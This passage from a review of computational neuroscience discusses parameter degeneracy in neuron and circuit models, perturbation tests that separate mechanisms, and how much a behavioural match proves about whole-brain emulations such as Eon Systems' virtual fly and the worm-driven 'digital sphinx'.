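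In the toy model whose output is *a* × *b*, six pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 12 give an output of 12. If all six are equally common in the simulations, a network that gives each a probability of 1/6 has an average penalty of 1.79. If it instead gives one pair a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/10 each, the penalty rises to 2.03. Training therefore pushes the network to spread its probability over all the solutions.

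A search for the best fit need not cover the full set of solutions. Gonçalves and colleagues compared their method with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects the best models, on a single neuron with eight unknown parameters. The genetic algorithm's models fitted equally well, but they came from small parts of the solution set.

The result also depends on how the recording is summarised. Given only the number of spikes, the method found model neurons that fired the right number of spikes but at the wrong times. Adding features of the voltage narrowed the posterior and brought it closer to the true parameters. Some parameters, such as the potassium conductance, became well constrained, while others, such as the speed of a slow adaptation current, remained uncertain.

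Modellers do most of the computing before they analyse a real recording. For a model of potassium channels, a million simulations took about 1,000 processor-hours and training the network took another 150. The network could then analyse a new recording in less than 10 milliseconds.

### A path between distant pyloric circuits

Gonçalves and colleagues applied the method to a recording from a crab's ganglion. They summarised the rhythm with the fifteen features from the 2004 search and three more that measure how long each cell's voltage stays high. They simulated 18.5 million circuits and trained the network on the roughly 174,000 (0.9 per cent) in which all three cells burst.

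The posterior again covered wide ranges of many conductances. To explore its shape, the team picked two circuits that closely matched the recording but had very different conductances. They then found a path between the two that stayed within regions of high probability. Circuits along this path kept the rhythm, even though their conductances changed substantially. When the team left the path in the direction where probability fell fastest, the rhythm broke down after a step only 1/27 as long as the path.

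A circuit could therefore in principle change gradually from one of these settings to the other without losing its rhythm. However, one path does not prove that all solutions are connected, and Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to rule out isolated groups of solutions that the method missed.

The conductances depended on one another, even though most pairs were only weakly correlated across the posterior. When the team drew each conductance separately from its own distribution of workable values, the resulting circuits rarely produced a pyloric rhythm. A toy model with three parameters shows why. If *a* × *b* × *c* must equal 12, then *a* = 2 works with *b* = 6 when *c* is 1, and with *b* = 2 when *c* is 3. Across all solutions, *a* is therefore a poor predictor of *b*, even though it determines *b* exactly once *c* is fixed.

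When the team fixed all but two conductances in the circuit, they again found that only a narrow range of combinations of the remaining two worked. The two were often strongly correlated, especially if they belonged to the same cell. In all three cells, for example, a larger A-current went with a larger h-current, as experimenters had found in real PD and LP neurons. The lack of strong correlations in the earlier search for model LP neurons therefore does not mean that an individual cell can change its conductances independently.

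The method becomes difficult with more than about 30 parameters, and the user has to choose the prior, the summary and the type of network. Training also involves chance, so *Probabilistic inference of homonymous and heteronymous recurrent inhibition in human muscles*, which applied the method to recordings of human motor neurons, repeated the training from different random starting points. The posteriors stayed broadly similar and varied most where they were already wide. This is a useful check on the training, but every run uses the same model, so the runs could produce similar posteriors even if the model has the wrong mechanism.

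### Adding an energy requirement

Modellers can narrow the solution set further by requiring circuits to use little energy. Neurons use energy to pump back the ions that cross their membranes, and opposing currents can increase the number of ions they must pump. The two example cells described earlier had the same total current of −80 nanoamperes, but the one with opposing sodium and potassium currents had three times as much ion flow to reverse.

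Deistler, Macke and Gonçalves (2021), in *Energy efficient network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, used a machine learning method to find pyloric models that matched experimental data. Models with similar activity could use very different amounts of energy. The energy-efficient models had a narrower but still considerable range of conductances. Tolerating temperature changes did not necessarily require more energy, and circuits with widely different conductances could be both efficient and tolerant.

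An energy limit is also a different kind of evidence from a recording, because it rules out wasteful circuits only if crabs use energy economically. They may not if they keep any circuit that is "good enough".

### Populations of neurons from spike times alone

Experimenters often record only the times at which a neuron fires, because an electrode outside the cell can detect spikes without measuring the membrane voltage. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only these spike times. The method uses three numbers, one each for the fast, slow and very slow timescales. The controller that switched model circuits between gallop and trot uses the same three.

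A neural network takes a list of spike times and returns a probability distribution over the slow and very slow numbers. It does not estimate the fast one, which varies little in neurons that fire spontaneously. The program draws one pair of values from the distribution as a target. It then chooses some of a model neuron's conductances at random and calculates the others so that the cell meets the target. Different random choices give neurons with different conductances but similar firing.

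The first calculation is approximate because, in the STG model, the effect of some conductances depends on the others. Repeating it five times reduces the error about 15-fold. The process produces a population of neurons within milliseconds on an ordinary computer.

Brandoit and colleagues trained the network on 1.2 million simulated STG neurons. To check what it had learned, they used its internal representation of the spike times to predict properties of the firing. It distinguished steady firing from bursting 99.83 per cent of the time, and its other errors were small compared with the variation in the data:

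| Property | Average error | Standard deviation in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of steady firing | 0.11 Hz | 3.02 Hz |
| Firing rate within a burst | 2.26 Hz | 47.91 Hz |
| Frequency of bursts | 0.15 Hz | 1.11 Hz |
| Burst duration | 0.81 ms | 7.85 ms |
| Spikes per burst | 0.16 | 2.25 |

These figures measure only how well the network reads a spike train. To test the resulting neurons, the team simulated four groups of 256 neurons, passed their spike times through the whole process and built a new neuron from each. The new groups closely reproduced the firing of the originals. After partial retraining, the method also worked on a model of dopamine neurons, which have different channels.

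All these tests used simulated neurons of a type the method was built for. Brandoit and colleagues say a complete validation would compare the inferred conductances with measurements from real neurons that fire similarly. The spread of conductances in a generated population depends partly on how the program draws its random values, so until someone makes that comparison, we won't know whether the spread is wider or narrower than in animals.

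Spike times also contain no direct information about voltage changes below the firing threshold, so the method cannot reproduce some of these changes. It does not yet cover neurons that fire only when something excites them and leaves out synapses. Steady firing is harder to interpret than bursting because many combinations of the slow and very slow numbers give the same firing rate. Recording the cell's response to a known current could distinguish some of these combinations.

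### When a good fit finds the wrong mechanism

Reporting a set of models helps only if the real mechanism is among them. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that a modeller can easily exclude the real mechanism by recording too few neurons. They fitted student networks to the activity of some of the neurons in teacher networks whose mechanisms they knew.

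The teachers kept a running total of an input signal, which requires memory. One teacher was a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity excites itself just enough to persist. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern fades quickly but first passes the signal to the next. Both follow the equation

$$\tau\,\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Jz + bu$$

where *z* is the activity, *u* is the input, *b* sets how the input enters, and *J* contains the connections. If a pattern feeds back a fraction λ of itself, it fades with a time constant of

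$$\tau_\lambda = \frac{\tau}{1-\lambda}$$

If τ is 10 milliseconds, a line attractor with λ = 0.99 holds a signal for about a second. In a chain, λ is zero and each pattern lasts about 10 milliseconds, but 100 patterns in a row can also hold the signal for about a second.

The students saw 5 per cent of each teacher's neurons and had five dimensions of internal activity. They reproduced the recorded activity very well in both cases. To identify the mechanism, Qian and colleagues used a score that other researchers had applied to real recordings:

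$$\log_2\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}$$

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants, and researchers take a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. In the group's shorter paper, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, the student of the line attractor scored 6.67 and the student of the chain scored 6.13. The chain's true score is 0, because all its time constants are equal, but its student had a spurious pattern that lasted about 70 times as long as any of the student's other patterns.

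A chain's memory grows with its length, so a chain of five 10-millisecond patterns could hold a signal for only about 50 milliseconds. To match a longer memory, the student model needed a pattern that sustained itself. Choosing the simplest model that explains most of the activity would limit the chain's memory further, since it would select a student with at most two dimensions.

Four other ways of fitting networks also produced false mechanisms when the teachers were nonlinear. Some students settled into rhythms that the teacher could not sustain. Adding hidden units for the unrecorded neurons did not remove the problem. But the student did recover the line attractor correctly, and Qian and colleagues proved that students do not overestimate the longest time constant when the teacher's connections are symmetric.

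Recording more neurons should help. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) found that reconstructions from very sparse samples can differ widely from the true dynamics, even when the modeller knows the equations. But more data of the same kind may not be enough. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* trained models on a neuron's current and voltage. Additional current recordings made the fitted models more alike but did not establish that the models had recovered the neuron's dynamics.

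Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the activity directly. If an experimenter briefly excited the last pattern in the chain, the extra activity would fade within about 10 milliseconds, whereas extra activity along a line attractor would persist. It is still unclear how precisely such a disturbance would have to be targeted in a real brain. Several groups have used fitted models to argue that line attractors underlie behaviours such as aggression in mice. The student networks show that a good fit and a high score are weak evidence for these claims, though they do not show that the claims are wrong.

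### The model that fitted better and predicted worse

A perturbation can reverse the ranking of two models. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on optogenetic experiments, which use light to activate neurons that carry a light-sensitive channel.

They began with a simple case that normal recordings cannot resolve. Two brain areas, A and B, are either both active or both silent, and each outcome occurs half of the time. In one mechanism, an outside input activates A, and A activates B. In the other, each area has its own input and activates the other. For both areas to be active half of the time, each input in the second mechanism must arrive with a probability of

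$$1 - \sqrt{1-0.5} \approx 0.293$$

The two mechanisms give identical results in normal trials, so running more of those trials cannot show which one is correct. If an experimenter silences B, A is still active in 50 per cent of trials under the first mechanism but in only 29.3 per cent under the second. A little over 30 such trials would give typical odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the correct mechanism.

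Sourmpis and colleagues then built two reference circuits of 500 spiking neurons, one with feedback from B to A and one without. Neurons in the two circuits had almost the same average activity. The team trained two kinds of network to reproduce 1,000 trials from each circuit and tested them on 1,000 others. One kind was generic, with no limits on its connections. The other had spiking neurons and biological constraints: each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory, inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and connections between areas were sparse.

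The team measured how much each network's activity differed from that of its reference circuit. They also tested the networks on recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch on a whisker. The mouse models had 1,500 neurons in six brain areas.

| Test | Generic network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trials, circuit without feedback (distance) | 0.16 | 0.19 |
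| Normal trials, circuit with feedback (distance) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Perturbed trials, circuit without feedback (distance) | 1.15 | 0.25 |
| Perturbed trials, circuit with feedback (distance) | 1.22 | 0.28 |
| Change in response rate in reference circuits (error, percentage points) | 48.5 | 7 |
| Normal trials, mice (distance) | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Change in licking in mice (error, percentage points) | 21 | 16 |

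The generic network was slightly better on normal trials because it was freer to adjust its connections. But this freedom also let a unit that stood for an inhibitory neuron excite other cells, or directly inhibit cells in another area. Such errors can cancel out in normal activity. To silence an area with light, experimenters usually excite its inhibitory neurons. When the simulated light drove all the inhibitory units in B at once, the errors no longer cancelled out, and A responded in every trial.

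The team removed the constraints one at a time. Perturbed trials became much harder to predict when neurons could both excite and inhibit, or when inhibition could cross between areas. Removing spikes made no significant difference to these predictions, and it lowered the distance on normal mouse trials to 0.64, almost as low as the generic network's. Constraints improved the predictions when they determined the light's effect, not simply because they added biological detail.

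*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) gives similar evidence from a simulated zebrafish. It compared models with and without a list of which neurons in one group connect to which in another. The model without the list largely missed the true interactions and relied on false connections within the second group. The model with the list recovered both the signs and the relative sizes of the interactions, although the list contained neither.

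The mouse result is weaker than the one from the reference circuits. The team had no recordings of the mice's neural activity during the perturbations they used, so they could compare only the licking. They also set the strength of the simulated light to the value that made their own model best reproduce the mice's licking. This gave the constrained network an advantage, and the difference was only five percentage points.

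A reviewer suggested adding perturbed trials to the training data. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that this would probably improve the predictions, but they had too few such trials, and they wanted to test whether the models could predict the effects of perturbations that were not in the training data. A modeller who trains on some perturbations can still hold out others for testing.

### Choosing the next experiment

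Which type of experiment narrows a solution set most depends on how the remaining models differ. Testing models under more conditions can rule out many at once, but each condition may add little. About 60 per cent of Tang and colleagues' model pacemakers passed their temperature test, so the whole range of temperatures ruled out only about 40 per cent, which amounts to about 0.7 bits of information. An experimenter can still easily warm an entire circuit without knowing in advance which conductance matters.

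Measuring parameters directly gives more specific information, but conductances in the pyloric posterior are only weakly correlated, so measuring one would barely narrow the range of the others. The benefit grows with more measurements from the same circuit, because once most conductances are fixed, the rest can take only a narrow range of values.

Even direct measurements of a current can leave a model's parameters ambiguous. In *Identifying Manifold Degeneracy and Estimating Confidence for Parameters of Compartmental Neuron Models*, Namazifard, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) studied voltage-clamp recordings of the h-current. An additional experiment constrained the voltage at which the current reverses, but a curve of solutions remained for the other seven parameters.

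Internal recordings are most useful when the surviving models produce the same output in different ways, as the fly models with opposite motion preferences did. In *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents*, Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues (2025) recorded the voltages inside two STG neurons they had connected with a dynamic clamp, whereas a recording from outside the cells would show only their spikes. They used models trained on such internal recordings to predict the cells' voltages and the synaptic currents between them.

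When two mechanisms produce identical normal activity, an intervention can reveal more than any amount of passive recording, as the example of areas A and B shows. The models also have to represent the intervention correctly. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) sets out conditions under which modellers can identify a network's hidden activity from recordings with interventions, up to a change of coordinates. Its analysis of human brain recordings leaves out the electrodes near each stimulation site, because the stimulation overwhelms their signals.

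A modeller with a set of fitted models can compare possible experiments before doing any of them by simulating each experiment on every model. The modeller then chooses the experiment for which the models' predictions differ most, relative to the expected noise and the cost. This method would have selected the T4c recording in the fly. It would not have exposed the false line attractor if every model in the set had been too small to contain the chain.

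## What a behavioural match proves about a brain emulation

Researchers who model a small circuit can usually check the model against another recording from the ganglion. Those who build a computer copy of a whole brain have far less to check it against, and the easiest check is whether the copy behaves like the animal. How much a behavioural match proves depends partly on what the copy is supposed to be.

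### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, examined what it would take to scan a brain and run it as software. They called a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them, at some chosen level of detail. In their formal version, a brain has an internal state *x*, which changes at each time step and produces an output *O*:

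$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

Here *I* is the input, *f* is the rule that updates the state, and *g* turns the state into output. A copy has its own state *X* and update rule *F*. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

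Moore's lamps illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation. A lamp with four internal states can simulate a two-state lamp perfectly, but it does not emulate it, because four states cannot be matched one to one with two. A two-state lamp with an electronic switch does emulate one with a mechanical switch, as long as the two are compared only by switch position.

Sandberg and Bostrom saw that the strict definition is too demanding for a brain. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies behave differently, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. They therefore suggested a softer standard, in which the copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy then does something the original might have done, but not necessarily what it did. This standard is sensible, but the more error it tolerates, the more models meet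 it.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopted the same distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and illustrated it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain, so a great many systems could have produced the same pages.

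An examiner who asked only about events in the diary might see no difference between the two. To identify the language model, the examiner must ask about something outside the diary and already know the true answer.

### What modellers can check

Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that passive recordings are often not enough to determine the parameters of a whole-brain model uniquely, so modellers also need data from targeted perturbations. This agrees with the work on small circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues also found that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation.

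ZAPBench, one of the most advanced benchmarks they describe, tests models of the larval zebrafish brain. A model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity and must predict the next 30 for more than 70,000 neurons. This tests the model against activity inside the brain, which a behavioural test does not measure. But the recordings have only about one sample per second, too few to show individual spikes, and a model can predict normal activity well even if its connections are wrong. The generic networks that Sourmpis and colleagues trained did this, but their predictions failed when a simulated light silenced part of the circuit.

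Other researchers have proposed an "embodied Turing test". A virtual animal would pass if it behaved like the real one in new surroundings, whatever was happening inside it. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as more a concept than a working benchmark. They recommend combining several kinds of test, including predictions of neural activity, behaviour in a body, and responses to perturbations.

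The human brain is the hardest case because modellers would have the most unknown parameters and would depend most on behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording all its individual neurons will probably never be possible, and they warn that behaviour alone cannot confirm that a model has the right neural mechanisms.

### A virtual fly that walks, grooms and eats

The lack of agreed standards became a public problem in March 2026. Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, had connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video in which the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* reports that the chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm a couple of days later that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

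Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) then explained how the fly worked. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, taken from an adult fly's connectome. The body, an existing model with 87 joints, moves in a physics simulator. The brain and body models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. For example, touching sugar activates the brain model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.

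To control the body, the team read the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them. One type sets the forward speed, two types steer, and another starts grooming. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and said it made such choices "somewhat arbitrarily". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then turned the commands into leg movements. Eon Systems compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

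Eon Systems listed many of the limits itself. The model has almost no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger. A second model supplied activity in the fly's visual system, but the company called this "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did. The company also wrote that nobody should take the result as proof that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

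Given this design, the fly's gait is no evidence about its brain, because the controllers would move the legs the same way whichever network sent the command to go forward. The brain model does influence when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, and the connectome matters here because a signal from the antennae has to travel through particular connections to reach the grooming neurons. However, the same brain model had already reproduced the grooming and feeding responses without a body, so the video made them easier to see but added little evidence for them.

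The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argued that a body model with built-in skills can hide a brain model's mistakes. The body's controllers turn even a badly timed brain signal into a step, so a random signal generator or another animal's brain could be made to look like a fly. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation thinks validation should test whether the model's internal activity matches a living fly's, rather than whether the simulated fly reaches its food.

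That is a better test, but it also needs a tolerance. Animals of the same species differ, so anyone building an emulation has to decide whether the model should match one particular fly or fall within the range found across flies.

Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the criticism. He agreed that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that distinguished emulation from simulation. The report discloses that he holds shares in Eon.

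Turaga's objection is strongest for walking. A random network would probably be worse at grooming in response to dust, because nothing would route the signal from the antennae to the right descending neurons. Eon could have tested this by shuffling the connectome and rerunning the same scene, but its account mentions no such control.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd model they had begun the previous December. *The digital sphinx* (2026) describes a virtual fly that walks under the control of a worm's connectome.

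The brain was a network of the 302 neurons of *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of each connection, and the sending cell's transmitter determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Sensors in the fly's virtual body measured the angles of its legs and other parts and how those angles were changing. The team connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. An artificial neural network called the decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints.

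The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself towards those that score well. Moving the legs as real flies do earned a good score. The resulting fly walked with natural joint angles and leg coordination. A worm has no legs, so nothing in its nervous system evolved to control them.

One such counterexample is enough to show that a virtual animal can walk realistically with the wrong brain. Brunton's team also suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning took place in the decoder. One of the three reviewers pointed out that the team had not tested this, and asked them to shuffle the worm's connections or replace them with a random network. The reviewer also complained that most work on modelling behaviour from neural circuits lacks such controls. The control would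 show whether the worm's wiring contributed anything, but the main result does not depend on it, because a wrong brain has already produced realistic walking.

Two reviewers wondered whether the worm's brain was as irrelevant as it seemed. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, so their circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, which the decoder then adapted to six legs. Many arrangements of neurons can also produce rhythms. One reviewer suspected that the worm's connectome would do much worse at navigating by sight or keeping track of a direction.

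This objection limits how far the result extends, but it does not make walking a good test of a brain emulation. It is also unclear whether the worm's circuits produced the rhythm. Signals from the fly's moving legs drove those circuits, making their activity rise and fall with its steps, so the rhythm may have come from the feedback loop through the body. Cutting the sensory links, or sending the leg signals straight to the decoder, would help distinguish the two explanations.

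The third reviewer asked the hardest question: if the team had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly, could anything in the trained model have revealed whether it was meaningful? Walking could not have, because the sphinx also walked, and everyone knew beforehand that the sphinx model was wrong.

Eon used hand-set links and ready-made walking controllers in its fly, while Brunton's team trained a decoder to produce every joint movement in the sphinx. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join its model's parts together, but Eon's own account describes training only for the controllers. Both models share a weakness, because something other than the brain model could have produced the walk, such as Eon's controllers or the sphinx's decoder.

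### How much error still counts as walking

Even with the right brain, a modeller has to decide how closely the behaviour must match. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) measured how this choice affects the answer in a published simulation of a fly's walking circuit.

The simulation contains 4,604 neurons from the nerve cord. Stimulating one descending neuron makes the motor neurons fire rhythmically. Earlier researchers had cut the circuit down to 148 neurons that still produced a rhythm: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues removed neurons in many combinations and measured how much the strength of the rhythm fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged this drop over 32 random draws of the model's other parameters.

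| Neurons kept | Average loss | Within 0.05 | Within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 148 in the published circuit | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| 148, with a different interneuron in place of one of the three | 0.078 | No | Yes |
| 149, with a different set of four neurons besides the stimulated and motor neurons | 0.090 | No | Yes |
| 147, with any one of the three interneurons missing | 0.912 | No | No |

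With a tolerance of 0.05, the published circuit was the only one of the smallest size that passed. With a tolerance of 0.10, at least three different sets of 148 or 149 neurons passed. A researcher could therefore call the same circuit unique or degenerate, depending on the tolerance they chose.

The result also depends on whether a circuit must pass on average or in every draw. In the worst of the 32 draws, the published circuit lost 0.332, so it would fail the stricter rule at either tolerance. Adding a fourth interneuron cut the worst loss to 0.004. Among the sets tested, that neuron is therefore necessary only if every draw must pass.

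The tolerance had an even larger effect in a much bigger model, of a male fly's whole nervous system, with 176,422 neurons. When the motor response could lose no more than 0.05, the smallest set that Mahdavi and colleagues found had 113,578 neurons. When it could lose up to 0.5, the smallest set they found had 18,845, almost all of them sensory and motor neurons that they had decided in advance to keep.

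The answer also depends on which output the modeller measures. Mahdavi and colleagues ran the walking search again with a criterion based on how many motor neurons were rhythmic, and the search kept a largely different set of neurons. Besides the stimulated and motor neurons, which every set includes, the two solutions contained 11 different neurons and shared only three. Some of this difference may come from an imperfect search, since it kept 155 neurons for the original criterion although 148 were already known to be enough.

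The published circuit shows the same problem more clearly. It keeps its rhythm but reportedly no longer changes pace with the strength of the stimulus. It would pass a test for rhythm, even though a fly with that circuit might be able to walk but not speed up.

All these figures come from simulators with assumed neuron properties, and Mahdavi and colleagues do not claim that a living fly could do without the neurons they removed.

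### The hopeful reading

Degeneracy might make a brain easier to emulate. If many parameter sets produce the right activity, a copy needs only one of them, and nobody has to take exact measurements of all the conductances. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted experiments in which modellers had matched the same neural activity with different conductances, and suggested that an emulator might not need to detect every conductance.

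Evidence from living animals supports this view. Crabs with very different conductances all digest their food. Each crab also keeps replacing its ion channels, and a circuit that loses its modulatory inputs can recover its rhythm with new conductances. An emulation that reproduced today's conductances exactly would preserve them more precisely than the crab's own body does from one month to the next.

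An emulation could also include the regulation that keeps real neurons' activity near its targets. Stolting and Beer found that one set of activity targets could often maintain two quite different circuits. An emulation that began with slightly wrong values might therefore correct itself, if the modeller knew the targets and the errors were in properties that the regulation could adjust.

### The cautious reading

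Sandberg and Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. The good models seemed to lie on thin, fairly isolated sheets in parameter space, so a modeller would have to fit all the parameters quite precisely to get a good model.

Later work on the pyloric circuit supports the claim that solutions require precision more strongly than the claim that they are isolated. Gonçalves and colleagues found a narrow path between two distant circuits, which shows that solutions can be far apart and connected but still easy to miss.

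The correlations found between conductances make a circuit harder to copy, because measurement errors need not preserve them. Suppose a circuit works whenever conductance A is between 2.7 and 3.3 times conductance B, and the original animal has 60 units of A and 20 of B. A copy with 30 and 10 has half as much of each, but its ratio is still 3, so it works. Another copy has A 20 per cent too high and B 20 per cent too low, which gives 72 and 16. These values are much closer to the original's, but their ratio is 4.5, so the copy fails.

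Someone who builds an emulation by scanning a brain and estimating each value separately would make errors of this second kind. Better scans would help, and so would knowing which combinations of values matter, because those need to be measured accurately.

A solution set also holds only for the conditions tested, as the crashes under heat showed. A copy that is in the set for a resting animal at 11°C might be outside the set for the same animal when it is warm or injured, or when its dopamine levels are high.

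A brain also has to produce many outputs at once. In the toy model where *a* × *b* must equal 12, a whole curve of settings works. If the same two parameters also control a second output, which requires *a* + *b* to equal 8, only (2, 6) and (6, 2) are left. Some neurons in the crab's ganglion take part in both the pyloric and the gastric rhythm, so conductances that produce one rhythm perfectly might still be wrong for the other.

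A whole brain may still have more than one solution. Larger brains have more outputs to match but also many more parameters, and in the network of 100 neurons that Bauer and colleagues analysed, most directions in parameter space were still free. Nobody knows how these effects balance in a large brain. On the evidence so far, an emulator can probably get many individual values wrong and still match behaviour, but only if the errors compensate for one another. A match in one condition does not show whether they would also compensate in others.

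The aim of the emulation also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a copy that behaves like a typical member of a species from a copy of one individual, whose activity should resemble the original brain's more than any other's. The hopeful reading suits the first aim better, because any working pyloric circuit could plausibly belong to a crab. At ordinary temperatures, though, it may be impossible to tell which crab produced the rhythm. But at 31°C each circuit may fail in its own way, and a copy of one particular crab should fail as that crab does.

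### Do two crabs share a mechanism?

Whether two crabs with different conductances have the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. The mechanism is the same if we only describe the sequence of activity, since in both animals the pacemaker inhibits the LP and PY neurons, which then recover and fire in turn. If we include the size of each current, the mechanisms differ, because a potassium current that strongly affects the rhythm in one crab may have little effect in the other.

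Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven possible levels for an emulation, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. Level 4 represents spiking neurons and their connections. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and the state of modulation, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other chemicals. Most participants in a 2007 workshop thought that emulating a human brain would require a level between 4 and 6. Two crabs could therefore count as the same at level 4 and as different at level 5.

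To choose a level, Sandberg and Bostrom relied on what physicists call scale separation, where large-scale events do not depend on the details of smaller-scale ones. A programmer can predict what a computer will calculate without following the electric currents in its chips, but nobody can predict the large swirls in a turbulent fluid without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulating a brain is not feasible if it has no level below which the details stop mattering.

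The crab's ganglion suggests that the right level can change with the conditions. Between 7 and 23°C, one can describe the order and phases of the bursts fairly well without knowing a particular crab's conductances. Above 23°C, those conductances help determine whether the rhythm survives. A level 4 model might therefore be adequate for a crab in cool water but wrong for the same crab in a warm tide pool. Emulation is still possible, but a claim to have achieved it must specify the conditions as well as the level.

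People can also disagree about a match because they want different things from it. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) treats a model as accurate enough when we cannot tell its output from the biological system's, and adds that researchers may have to set the threshold by experiment, without a clear theory. By that standard, any circuit that drives a crab's stomach correctly is accurate enough. An engineer who wanted to replace a damaged ganglion could reasonably agree.

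A behavioural match is not enough for a pharmacologist who wants to predict what happens when a drug blocks the A-current. The model must also have the right amount of A-current, and two circuits with the same rhythm may have very different amounts. Someone who hopes to preserve a person by copying their brain may want even more. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that internal states can matter more than behaviour for this purpose, because people also care about thoughts, memories and conscious experience. In some theories, consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, so a feed-forward network could behave exactly like a recurrent one and still not be conscious. Behavioural tests cannot settle whether these theories are right, because their supporters and critics expect the same behaviour from both networks.

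People who care only about function and people who want the same causal process seem far apart when function is defined narrowly. The gap narrows as the copy has to function under more conditions. If it must work in heat, under drugs and after injury, the first group will need much of the same internal detail as the second.

### What a pass is worth

A failed behavioural test is strong evidence that something in the model is wrong. An example would be a virtual fly that does not groom when dust lands on its antennae, if a real fly reliably does. The fault may lie in the simulated body or in the links between body and brain, so the failure refutes the brain model only if those parts are reliable. The test also has to allow for natural variation, because a real fly does not behave exactly the same way every time.

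The value of a pass depends on how often wrong models would pass as well. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\,|\,\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\,|\,\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\,|\,\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\,|\,\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the right model would pass a test 95 per cent of the time. If wrong models would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is right by only 1.06. If wrong models would pass 5 per cent of the time, it multiplies them by 19. Starting odds of 1 to 10 would barely change in the first case and would rise to almost 2 to 1 in the second.

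In the search through twenty million model circuits, 2.2 per cent passed the test based on real lobsters. A pass therefore raises the odds that a circuit is one sure to pass, rather than one picked at random from the grid, by a factor of about 45. It doesn't distinguish between the 452,516 circuits that passed. A pass is also much weaker evidence if the modeller adjusted the circuit until it passed, because almost any flexible model would pass if adjusted that way. The decoder in the digital sphinx was trained to walk like a fly, so its walking provides very little evidence about the brain behind it.

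This suggests an answer to the reviewer who asked how anyone would have known that the sphinx was wrong. The modellers could put different brains into the same body, such as the real connectome, a shuffled version and another animal's connectome, and train each for the same amount of time. Walking doesn't test the brain if the body walks equally well with all of them, but if the fly can find its way home only with the real connectome, homing is at least some evidence for that connectome.

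Researchers could also test the method on a brain whose mechanism they already know. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed creating artificial brain data with a known answer and checking whether the reconstruction recovers it. Qian and colleagues ran a similar test with teacher and student networks, and found that a student could fit the data well and still have a line attractor that its teacher lacked.

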